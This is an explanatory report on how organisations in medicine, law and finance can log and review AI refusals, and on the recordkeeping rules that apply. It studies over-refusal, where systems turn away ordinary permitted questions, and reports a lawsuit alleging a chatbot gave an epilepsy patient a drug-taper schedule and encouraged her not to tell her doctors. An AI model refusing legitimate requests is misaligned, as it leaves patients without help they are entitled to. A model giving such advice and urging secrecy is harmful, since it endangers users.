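# Logging and reviewing AI refusals in medical, legal and financial services

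## What refusal policies are and the two ways they fail

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines all or the main part of a request because of policy, not inability. For example, a chatbot refuses if it can read a prescription but declines to say how many tablets to take. Failing to read a blurred prescription is not a refusal. Researchers who study language models commonly use a similar definition. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental-health support, gives it as intentional noncompliance with a request on grounds of safety, policy or context.

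Organisations in medicine, law and finance write refusal policies, which set out what their AI systems should decline and what the systems should say instead. A policy is divided into refusal categories. Each category covers one class of request, such as individual dosing advice, and has its own scope, reason and owner. The provider is the company that develops the model and sets its built-in refusals. The deployer is the hospital, bank, law firm or other organisation that puts the model into service and adds its own rules.

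Most of the requests are ordinary. A patient whose blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy asks whether she can take half. A tenant asks whether to sign the settlement his landlord's solicitor sent him. A woman of 58 asks whether to move her pension into a particular fund. None of them intends harm, and doctors, solicitors and financial advisers answer such questions every working day. A system might still decline all three, because a good answer depends on facts it does not have (the patient's kidney function, the strength of the tenant's claim, the woman's other savings) and because many jurisdictions reserve such advice for licensed professionals. Each request also has a part that a cautious system could safely answer, such as how common dizziness is with that class of drug. A partial answer gives the safe part and withholds or redirects the rest, so it falls between refusing and answering.

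### Where a refusal arises

A message to a chatbot passes through several pieces of software before a reply comes back, and any of them can produce a refusal.

The most familiar place for a refusal policy is the trained model. The provider trains the model to decline certain requests, and this disposition is stored in the model's numerical weights, which a deployer that rents the model cannot edit. Instructions can override some of these dispositions but not others. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public rulebook for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can set or change them. Then come instructions from the developer (usually the deployer, in this report's terms), instructions from the user, and finally guidelines that context can override without an explicit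 instruction.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of the February 2025 version by level. The rule that the model should provide information without giving regulated advice is listed as a developer-level default. Under this ranking, a hospital could loosen or tighten the rule for its own service, but a patient could not. Much of the decision about the tablets, the settlement and the pension therefore belongs to the deployer, even if it has never thought about the rule and has simply inherited the default.

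The provider's written policy is also an imperfect guide to what the model does, so a reviewer who wants to know what a system refuses has to examine its actual refusals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the gap. The company tries to keep the text up to three months ahead of the models, so training may lag behind it. Training sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts the text, and it can't cover every unusual context that arises when millions of people use a product. A model may also give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation.

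The second place is the deployer's instructions, which are placed ahead of every conversation and usually hidden from the user. They might tell the model to answer questions about medicines, not to advise on individual doses, and to refer urgent symptoms to the emergency line. A deployer can rewrite them in an afternoon, but they can have effects well beyond what they state. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models of the kind that an institution runs on its own machines, using harmless requests that look harmful, and found that the models refused more of them when the prompt set a criminal-law context. Even invoking legal authority increased refusals, and the paper points to a similar result for explicit authorisation in cybersecurity. The finding is limited to small models and criminal law, and large hosted models may behave differently. It does show that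 a deployer can add refusals just by describing the setting, without writing any rule against anything.

A third source is a filter, a separate program that classifies text but does not write it. A filter placed before the model can block a request that the model would have answered, and one placed after it can replace a finished answer with a stock message. Providers run filters, and deployers can add more. OpenAI says its rulebook describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. Software can also flag a message without stopping the reply. In the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's systems had identified 377 messages as self-harm content, a count that does not show how the chatbot replied.

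Finally, refusals can depend on routing, in which software chooses the model that replies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a router in ChatGPT that sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to slower reasoning models and, from October 2025, to an updated version of a faster model. Two people using the same product may therefore get replies from models trained to refuse differently. The provider controls the router in a consumer product. A deployer that builds its own service can also install a router, for instance to save money by sending easy questions to a cheaper model, and may not think of this as a decision about refusals.

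Refusals from different sources look alike to the user. A short apology and an offer of other help could come from the model's weights, the hospital's instructions, a filter or a model that the router has just picked. Some of this uniformity is deliberate. OpenAI tells its models to avoid hinting at hidden messages or logic that the recipient may not know about. In one of its examples, a shop forbids the assistant to reveal its instructions. When a customer asks to see them, the approved reply is that the assistant can't do that, followed by an offer to help with something else. This approach is reasonable because instructions can contain confidential material and most customers don't need an explanation of software layers. OpenAI says ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask, but the model's name does not identify the rule behind a refusal.

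Deployers see more than users do, but not everything. OpenAI may insert system messages without the deployer's knowledge, and it withholds the model's intermediate reasoning, though it sometimes provides a summary. The company commits to being open about important rules in its own consumer products, and it encourages but does not require business customers to do the same. This limited visibility makes refusals harder to correct, because the fix depends on which layer caused the refusal. If a filter blocks the question about the tablets, rewriting the hospital's instructions will not unblock it, and if those instructions are at fault, complaining to the provider will not help.

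### Two errors and who pays for them

A refusal policy can fail in two ways. The system can refuse a request that the policy's purpose would have allowed, which is a wrongful refusal, or answer one that it should have declined, which is a missed refusal.

| | The system refuses | The system answers |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy's purpose allows the request** | **Wrongful refusal.** The user pays first, in delay or in recourse to a worse source; staff pay when the question reaches them instead. | Correct answer |
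| **The system should decline the request** | Correct refusal | **Missed refusal.** The user pays first, in health, money or legal position; other people may suffer as well, and the deployer or provider may face a claim. |

The word "purpose" in the first definition matters because a refusal can follow a policy's wording and still be wrongful. Suppose a hospital bars its AI system from giving individual dosing advice, and a patient asks what "twice daily" on her label means. Read literally, the policy could cover her question. But its purpose is to stop software from setting or altering treatment, and explaining a label that a pharmacist has already printed does neither, so a refusal here is wrongful. The system may be applying a sensible rule too broadly, or the rule's author may have written it too broadly. Reviewers who judge by wording alone will not find rules that are too broad.

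Research papers call wrongful refusal "over-refusal" or "false refusal", but they usually use these terms more narrowly. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* uses over-refusal to mean the rejection of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, and builds on OR-Bench, a collection of 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are not. The question from the patient with the label resembles a request for regulated advice, not a toxic prompt, so a model could do well on a test of toxic-sounding prompts and still refuse her every time.

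The harm from wrongful refusals is real but spread across many people. A patient might wait on the phone for a pharmacist, ask a stranger on a forum, or halve a tablet without advice, and a tenant might miss a deadline. For people in distress, the refusal itself may hurt. *Beyond the Single Turn*, which gathered the views of users and mental-health professionals, asks designers to keep appropriate limits without adding to distress or undermining a person's route to care. OpenAI expects competition to correct some of the problem, because it believes deployers who restrict their users too heavily will lose ground in an open market. That is plausible for a shopping assistant but much less so for a hospital's, because few patients would change hospitals over an unhelpful chatbot, and a patient who gives up on it generates no complaint or lost sale.

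Missed refusals are harder to overlook when they go badly, as a recent lawsuit illustrates. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that her parents' complaint, filed on 27 October 2026, alleges that the GPT-4o model wrote a day-by-day schedule that took her from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died on or about 12 February. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* recounts that the chatbot had at first recommended medical supervision, so one long exchange may contain both a proper redirection and, if the allegation is true, the answer that the redirection should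 have prevented.

No court has ruled on the claims, and the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused the death. According to City News Service, OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". The company said that the model was an older one that is no longer available, that newer models better recognise situations needing urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

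The parents' case rests partly on how OpenAI ranked its rules. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point out that OpenAI's rulebook makes the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives its guidance against regulated medical advice lower authority. They argue that medication advice deserved the same hard limit. Rai's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* reports that OpenAI says AI can help people understand health information and prepare for appointments. Both points have force. A hard limit on everything to do with prescription drugs, if it worked, would block a tapering schedule, but it would also turn away a patient who wants help listing questions for her neurologist. A narrower limit would allow that help but make it more likely that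 the AI also provides the schedule.

Deployers are more likely to notice missed refusals than wrongful ones. A missed refusal can lead to a lawsuit from an identifiable person, whereas wrongful refusals show up, if at all, as slightly more phone calls. An institution that adjusts its policy only when a problem reaches its lawyers will tend to tighten the policy and seldom loosen it.

### Static policies and a worked case

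A static policy is one that its owner writes, approves and then leaves alone until something goes wrong. Even a policy that was good when approved can become outdated as circumstances change. The provider may update the model, a filter or the router, causing the system to refuse different requests under the same written rules, which is called behaviour drift. Request drift occurs when different people start using the service, or the same people ask about new things or word their questions differently. Professional knowledge also changes, and with it the advice that a careful practitioner would give. Changes in the law may alter which answers are permitted.

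In a fictional example, a hospital group runs a medicines assistant for patients on a model rented from a provider. Patients ask about side effects, missed doses, storage and whether two medicines can be taken together. Under the group's policy, the assistant should decline to give individual dosing advice, among other things, and direct the patient to a pharmacist. In one month the assistant receives 200,000 requests. It refuses 6,000 of them, a refusal rate of 3%, and answers the other 194,000.

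The rate looks informative and says very little about error. Write *W* for the number of wrongful refusals in the month and *M* for the number of missed refusals. The assistant then refused correctly 6,000 − *W* times and answered correctly 194,000 − *M* times, and the requests that it ought to have declined number 6,000 − *W* + *M*. Its success in catching them is the share

(6,000 − *W*) / (6,000 − *W* + *M*).

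If *W* and *M* are both zero, the share is 100% and the policy works perfectly. If *W* and *M* are both 3,000, the assistant should still have declined 6,000 requests, but it declined only half of them and wrongly turned away 3,000 patients. The monthly report shows 3% in both cases.

Wrongful refusals are also easier to find than missed refusals. They are all among the 6,000 refusals, a set small enough for pharmacists to sample and read. The missed refusals are among the 194,000 answers, which a record of refusals alone omits.

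## What medical, financial and legal rules require to be recorded and reviewed

Few rules require the hospital group to keep its 6,000 refusals or its 194,000 answers. Most recordkeeping law in medicine, finance and legal practice predates chatbots and was written for other purposes, such as preserving evidence of what brokers told investors or finding out who had looked at a patient's file. These laws cover a refusal only if it counts as a message that a firm sent or as a computer system event that must be logged. A California law on companion chatbots comes closer to covering refusals, because it requires operators to count referrals to crisis services.

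Much of the recent material on AI logs is guidance rather than law. An organisation that breaches a duty in a statute or regulation can face a penalty. Guidance describes what a regulator or professional body considers good practice, and a firm may depart from it. The difference matters to reviewers because people often quote guidance as if it were law, especially on how long to keep logs and how often to review them.

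### Finance: messages to investors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American broker-dealers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its members must follow its rules, but the oversight report it publishes each year is not binding. FINRA released the 2026 edition on 9 December 2025 and gave generative AI its own section, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

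FINRA's *GenAI* section lists practices that firms "may want to consider". One is to keep monitoring prompts and responses after a system goes into use, which may include storing prompt and output logs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors or bias. A firm that did all this would have most of what a refusal review needs. But FINRA doesn't mention refusals or specify how long to keep the logs or how often to check outputs. Its examples of error are hallucinations and bias, which are faults in what a system asserts, so a chatbot that refused every request would produce neither.

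The binding duties come from existing rules. FINRA reminds firms that its rules, including those on supervision, communications and recordkeeping, are technologically neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep the business communications they send and receive for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. In answers to questions about its advertising rules, published in May 2024, FINRA applied the communications rules to chatbots that deal with investors, so firms must supervise those exchanges and keep them.

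Suppose the 58-year-old woman asks a broker's chatbot her pension question, and it declines to answer. Her question is a communication the firm received and the refusal is one it sent, so the firm must keep both, even though the rule doesn't mention AI or refusals. It must also keep the chatbot's answers to other customers, which include the ones it should have refused to give.

The archive may still be a poor source for reviewing refusals. The rule does not require the firm to label a message as a refusal, name the policy category behind it or record which layer of software produced it. The rule applies to messages, so it does not clearly cover a draft answer that a filter blocked before the customer saw it.

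SEC Rule 204-2 requires investment advisers to keep certain records for five years, including written communications about recommendations and advice they have given or propose to give. A chatbot's advice about a pension fund would fall within that description. It is less certain that a refusal to advise would, so an adviser that kept only what the rule clearly requires could keep its chatbot's answers but not its refusals.

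PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports on a July panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers. The panelists said that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set AI-specific retention requirements, and that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. Red Oak, a technology firm, assembled the panel, and technology suppliers may gain if firms decide to archive more, but the panel's description of current requirements agrees with FINRA's own text.

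Some binding rules set a review interval, but they cover a firm's controls as a whole. FINRA requires its members to test their supervisory procedures and report the results to senior management at least once a year. The SEC requires investment advisers to review their compliance policies annually. These reviews should cover a chatbot's refusal policy if the firm has written it into those procedures or policies, but they could easily miss it if it exists only as instructions an engineer wrote in the model's prompt.

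Examiners may also compare an assistant's refusals with the firm's public claims. On 23 October 2026 the SEC's examiners published their priorities for the coming fiscal year. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, these include checking whether a firm's operations and controls match what it has told investors about its use of AI. If a firm told customers that its assistant never gives personal recommendations, any archived conversation in which the assistant gave one instead of refusing would be evidence that the statement was false.

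In credit law, "refusal" means a lender's decision to turn down an application, and a log should distinguish this from an AI's refusal to answer. A lender that turns down an application must generally notify the applicant and give the reasons or offer to give them, and Regulation B requires it to keep the records of a consumer application for 25 months. Those rules concern credit decisions, and a chatbot that declines to say which loan would suit a customer has not normally made one.

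### Finance: what bank supervisors expect

Until 2026, American banks took their standards for checking models from SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It asked banks to review each model at least once a year, and people still cite it for that interval. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew it on 17 April 2026. Its replacement is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

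The new guidance sets no annual interval for validating models. The agencies write that the timing and frequency of validation vary with a model's purpose and method, how often it changes, the limits of the data and other practical constraints. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also state that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although they can still act on a breach of law or an unsafe practice that results from poor model management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) quotes an earlier bulletin that had already told community banks the old guidance did not require annual validation.

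A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are novel and changing quickly. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for them through its ordinary risk management. A bank that cites SR 11-7 as its reason for validating a chatbot every year is therefore relying on a withdrawn document, and its replacement, SR 26-2, does not cover the chatbot. The annual review may still be sensible, but the bank has to justify it on other grounds.

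The guidance excludes the chatbot itself but may cover some of the filters around it. The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates, and the guidance covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A filter that scores each message for the probability that it asks for regulated advice arguably fits that definition, but one that blocks a fixed list of words does not, because the agencies exclude deterministic rules. On this reading, some of a bank chatbot's refusals could be caused by a model that the guidance covers.

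Parts of SR 26-2 would work well for reviewing refusals if a bank chose to apply them. The agencies describe monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. That description covers what this report calls request drift. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers, understand the subject and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

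In April the OCC said that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described this request as a plan in June, and the agencies appear not to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has published its own request that touches on AI agents, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that it is about how the agency examines banks' information technology.

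The OCC has filled part of the gap for its own examiners. On 4 November 2026 it published a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). An executive order of October 2026 led federal agencies to use that term for what they had previously called artificial intelligence, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The framework applies to ordinary customer-service chatbots as well as to more advanced systems.

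The AI supervisory framework that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners creates no new duties. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that its language is mostly about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. But banks will read it for signs of what examiners will ask. Three of its sixteen components, those on performance monitoring, testing, and documentation and auditability, bear directly on a refusal log, though none of the sixteen is specifically about refusals.

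Two of the OCC's concerns, one-off validation and record-keeping, apply to refusals with little adaptation. Steptoe reports that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with model updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications. That is a stronger argument for repeated review than anything in SR 26-2. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions among the framework's considerations, and adds lawyers' advice that banks should be able to preserve prompts and activity logs after an incident. It is debatable whether declining a customer's question is a "significant action". Most of the examples that commentators draw from the framework involve a system doing or asserting too much, such as misquoting a fee or moving money without authority.

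State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that federal examiners are also asking banks in private whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents.

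A bank that rents its model also needs its supplier to tell it when the model changes, or it cannot log the right version. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes a framework that encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require advance notice of material changes. General guidance on suppliers is also becoming looser. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports a proposal to replace the agencies' 2023 guidance, with comments due by 16 November 2026. Under the proposal, failure to follow the new guidance would not by itself lead to supervisory action. Banks that want notice of updates will probably have to negotiate for it.

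Banks' practice seems to lag well behind even the permissive guidance. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* describes a benchmarking study in which roughly half the banks kept logs but used them mainly for audits or for investigating problems after they occurred. Only one respondent, a specialist European lender, said it recorded and reviewed all prompts and outputs from the generative models it used. The study covers only the banks that responded, and others may do better or worse, but it suggests that banks can keep logs without routinely reviewing them.

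### Medicine: access logs and device reports

The main logging duty for American hospitals comes from the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law of 1996. The rule covers health plans, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient information for them. Its audit-control standard requires these organisations to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in any system containing or using electronic health information. Another provision requires them to review records such as audit logs and access reports "regularly", but sets no interval.

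These provisions exist for security, so that a hospital can find out who opened a patient's file, when, and whether they had a legitimate reason. The hospital group in the example could probably meet the standard by logging each patient's login, each record the assistant consulted and the time of each event, without storing the text of any refusal. Its security officer could then pass an audit even though its pharmacists would have no refusal text to review.

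HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations to keep certain documents for six years from the date they were created or were last in effect, whichever is later. These are the written policies and procedures that the rule requires, and written records of any action, activity or assessment that it requires an organisation to document. The rule does not list raw audit logs, and whether they count as such documentation is disputed. A signed note that someone reviewed the logs fits the wording better than the logs themselves. Compliance manuals often state that HIPAA requires logs to be kept for six years, and many organisations keep them that long to be safe.

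The refusal policy doesn't obviously fall under the six-year rule either, because it concerns clinical safety and the Security Rule covers information security. HIPAA also sets no retention period for medical records, leaving that mostly to the states. If the hospital group files a patient's conversation in her chart, the state's retention period for charts will apply to the whole conversation, including any refusal. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025, so anyone relying on these provisions should confirm which version is in force.

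A patient's question about her lamotrigine or blood-pressure tablets is health information once the hospital stores it with her name. The hospital must then secure the log, limit who reads it and have a suitable contract with any outside company that stores it. These duties do not prevent pharmacists from reviewing refusals as part of checking the quality of the service.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some health software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded certain software that supports decisions by health professionals, provided, among other conditions, that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The exclusion doesn't cover software for patients, so whether a patient's medicines assistant is a device depends largely on its intended use. Software that explains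 labels and sends dosing questions to a pharmacist has a stronger case for avoiding device regulation than software that sets doses. The refusal policy supports that case, but the case could weaken if the assistant often answers questions it should refuse.

If the assistant is a medical device, federal reporting rules apply to both its manufacturer and the hospital that uses it. Both must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. A malfunction includes a failure to perform as intended, so a wrongful refusal could be reportable if it was dangerous enough. Hospitals must keep files on these events for two years, and manufacturers must keep them for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. These duties apply only when there is a suspected harm or a dangerous malfunction,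 so most wrongful refusals fall outside them.

The FDA's advice on monitoring after release is mostly not binding. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices plan how to monitor performance once a product is in use. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application if it follows the plan. The plan could include tests of refusal behaviour before each update, but the FDA does not require such tests to be included.

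### Law: supervision, confidentiality and privilege

No American rule of legal ethics requires a firm to log its AI system's refusals. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only in the form each state adopts, and opinions interpreting those rules. Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, was its first on generative AI and applies existing duties, including competence, confidentiality, communication with clients and supervision. Under the opinion, lawyers who manage a firm should set clear policies on the permitted use of AI, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff follow them. The opinion sets no retention period or review interval.

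A law firm could reasonably treat a periodic check of AI refusals as part of supervision. If its AI research assistant refuses every question about sexual offences, junior lawyers on a criminal case will turn to another tool, perhaps one the firm has not approved. The supervising partner will not learn of this from a policy that only lists approved software.

Lawyers' duty of confidentiality, by contrast, is a reason to log less. The ABA advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and says a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A log creates another copy of that information, often held by a supplier. Later opinions apply similar principles, including the Texas ethics committee's Opinion 705 (February 2025) on generative AI and the New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6 on tools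 that record and summarise client conversations. These opinions guide lawyers and disciplinary bodies, but the enforceable duty is in each state's rules.

The fixed retention period in the ABA's model rules, five years after a representation ends, applies to records of clients' money and property. State rules on client files may cover an AI conversation if the law firm has put it in the file.

Litigation creates a wider duty that also applies to hospitals and banks. An organisation that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure a court can sanction an organisation that loses electronic records it should have kept. A deployer that deletes conversations after 30 days must stop deleting relevant ones once a patient's lawyer writes to complain. The duty has no fixed length, and any help it gives a review is incidental, because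 it preserves conversations related to a dispute rather than a fair sample of all conversations.

An opponent in a legal case may ask to see saved conversations with an AI. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither applied to documents that a criminal defendant had created with a public version of the chatbot Claude. The chatbot was not a lawyer, its terms gave the defendant no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and his lawyers had not directed him to use it.

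A federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The judge treated the plaintiff's ChatGPT material as work product and refused to order her to hand it over. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Michigan plaintiff was preparing her own case without a lawyer, and work-product protection usually survives disclosure to a third party unless the disclosure makes an opponent likely to get the material. Neither decision binds other courts.

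Whether legal privilege protects a refusal log depends largely on who runs the service and why. A tenant who asks a public chatbot about a settlement has a weak claim to privilege in the exchange, even if the chatbot declines to advise him. A client has a stronger claim when using an assistant that a law firm runs under its lawyers' direction and with confidentiality terms. The firm could weaken that claim by letting an outside supplier read the conversations to tune the filter, so it should decide who can read the log before it starts collecting one.

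### The European Union: logs for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging duties of any law discussed here, but they apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and check how it is operating. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers and requires them to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

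Article 72 concerns review more than storage. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan, but the Act doesn't set an interval for this review. None of these articles mentions refusals, although a provider could hardly leave them out of its monitoring where a refusal is itself dangerous. For example, a triage system that declines to assess a patient with chest pain creates the kind of risk that logging under Article 12 is meant to identify.

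In finance, the high-risk list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. In health, it covers systems used for emergency triage and for public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare services. AI in medical devices also counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment. In law, the list covers tools that help courts research and interpret facts and law, and similar tools used in alternative dispute resolution.

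Two of the three people in the opening examples would therefore get little from these articles, because a chatbot that advises tenants does not assist a court and investment advice is not on the list. The patient's medicines assistant could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device under EU law, and software that informs treatment decisions often falls into a class that requires outside assessment.

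None of these duties applies yet. The EU's 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring and court tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data-protection law already applies and limits record-keeping, since an organisation may not keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A deployer that wants two years of conversations to study drift must justify keeping them that long. Removing names from older records may be easier to defend than keeping everything.

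### Companion chatbots and the counting of referrals

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, they must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. New York's law on AI companions requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but it does not require operators to report the number of referrals.

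A referral is not always a refusal, because the chatbot may give a crisis number and carry on talking. The Californian figure is still the closest thing in current law to a compulsory count of how often a system redirected its users, but like the hospital's 3%, it does not show how many cases the system missed. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service and some other business purposes, so it probably does not cover the hospital group's medicines assistant.

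The table uses "none" where the text sets no figure.

| Field | Source | What must or should be kept | For how long | Stated review interval | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: US broker-dealers | SEC Rule 17a-4 and FINRA rules | Business communications, including chatbot exchanges with investors | 3 years | Annual testing of supervisory procedures as a whole | Yes |
| Finance: US investment advisers | SEC Rule 204-2 and compliance rule | Listed records, including communications about advice | 5 years | Annual review of compliance policies as a whole | Yes |
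| Finance: US broker-dealers | FINRA, 2026 oversight report | Prompt and output logs; model versions | None | "Regular" checks | No |
| Finance: US banks | Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Model inventory and documentation; generative AI excluded | None | Left to the bank | No |
| Finance: US national banks | OCC, framework for examiners | Records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions | None | None | No |
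| Medicine: US | HIPAA audit controls and activity review | Activity in systems that hold electronic health information | Disputed for raw logs | "Regularly" | Yes |
| Medicine: US | HIPAA documentation rule | Security policies and required written records | 6 years | Periodic | Yes |
| Medicine: US devices | FDA device reporting rules | Files on reportable deaths, injuries and malfunctions | 2 years; for manufacturers, the device's expected life if longer | None; events trigger reports | Yes |
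| Law: US | ABA Formal Opinion 512 | No log; policies on the use of AI | None | None | No; state conduct rules bind |
| All fields: US litigation | Duty to preserve evidence | Records relevant to an expected or current lawsuit | Until the duty ends | None | Yes |
| EU high-risk systems | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs | At least 6 months | None; deployers monitor operation | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
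| EU high-risk systems | AI Act, Article 72 | Performance data under a monitoring plan | Collected over the system's lifetime | None; monitoring is continuous | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Companion chatbots: California | Senate Bill 243 | Annual count of crisis referrals | None | Annual report from July 2027 | Yes |

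## Dividing refusals into categories that can be reviewed

Suppose the hospital group files all 6,000 of the month's refusals under "medical advice", and its pharmacists find that 600 of them, or 10%, were wrongful. The group can't tell from that overall rate which of its rules need repair. If 4,500 of the refusals concerned changes of dose and only 90 of those were wrongful, the rule on doses is working well, with an error rate of 2%. The other 510 errors then fall among 1,500 refusals of questions about labels, storage and side effects, a rate of 34%. In that case, the group should repair the rule for those questions and leave the rule on doses alone.

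A broad category can also cause wrongful refusals. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* told a chatbot that one drink now made him very tired, though a couple of drinks hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. Nobody outside the provider knows which rule produced that reply, but a rule against "medical advice" easily could have, because his remark mentions alcohol, ageing and the body.

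Very narrow categories have the opposite problem. If the group made one for each of 300 medicines, the average category would contain 20 refusals a month, and those for rare medicines would often contain none. Two wrongful refusals out of 20 also give a rate of 10%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. It is sensible to split a category only when its parts need different reasons, replies or owners. The record of each refusal can include the medicine's name, so that a pharmacist can still search for it.

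### The category entry

Each category needs a written entry that a reviewer can check refusals against. Here is the full entry for the hospital group's most important category.

| Field | Individual dose changes (hospital medicines assistant) |
|---|---|
| Scope | Requests to say what dose a particular person should take, or whether that person should start, raise, lower, split, taper or stop a medicine |
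| Reason | The right dose depends on facts the assistant cannot check, such as kidney function and other medicines, and a wrong change can cause serious harm |
| Law or professional standard | State laws that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals; the group's own medicines policy; the model provider's terms |
| Permitted users | None in the patient service; pharmacists and prescribers have a separate tool with its own entry |
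| Just inside | "My blood-pressure tablets make me dizzy. Can I take half?" |
| Just outside | "What does 'twice daily' on my label mean?" "How common is dizziness with these tablets?" |
| Response to give instead | Explain how common the side effect is; ask the patient not to change the dose before speaking to a pharmacist; give the pharmacy's number and hours; direct anyone who has fainted or has chest pain to emergency care |
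| Owner | The chief pharmacist |
| Last review | 14 September 2026 |
| Events that reopen it | An update to the model, a filter or the router; a new safety warning about a medicine; a change in prescribing law; an injury after an answer or a refusal; a decision to admit new kinds of user |

A scope written in general terms leaves reviewers to guess at the boundary, so the two rows of examples show where the owner meant it to run, using two similar questions that fall on either side. Reviewers need the reason because they judge a refusal by the policy's purpose as well as its wording. The group also needs a named owner, because otherwise nobody has the authority to settle a disputed case.

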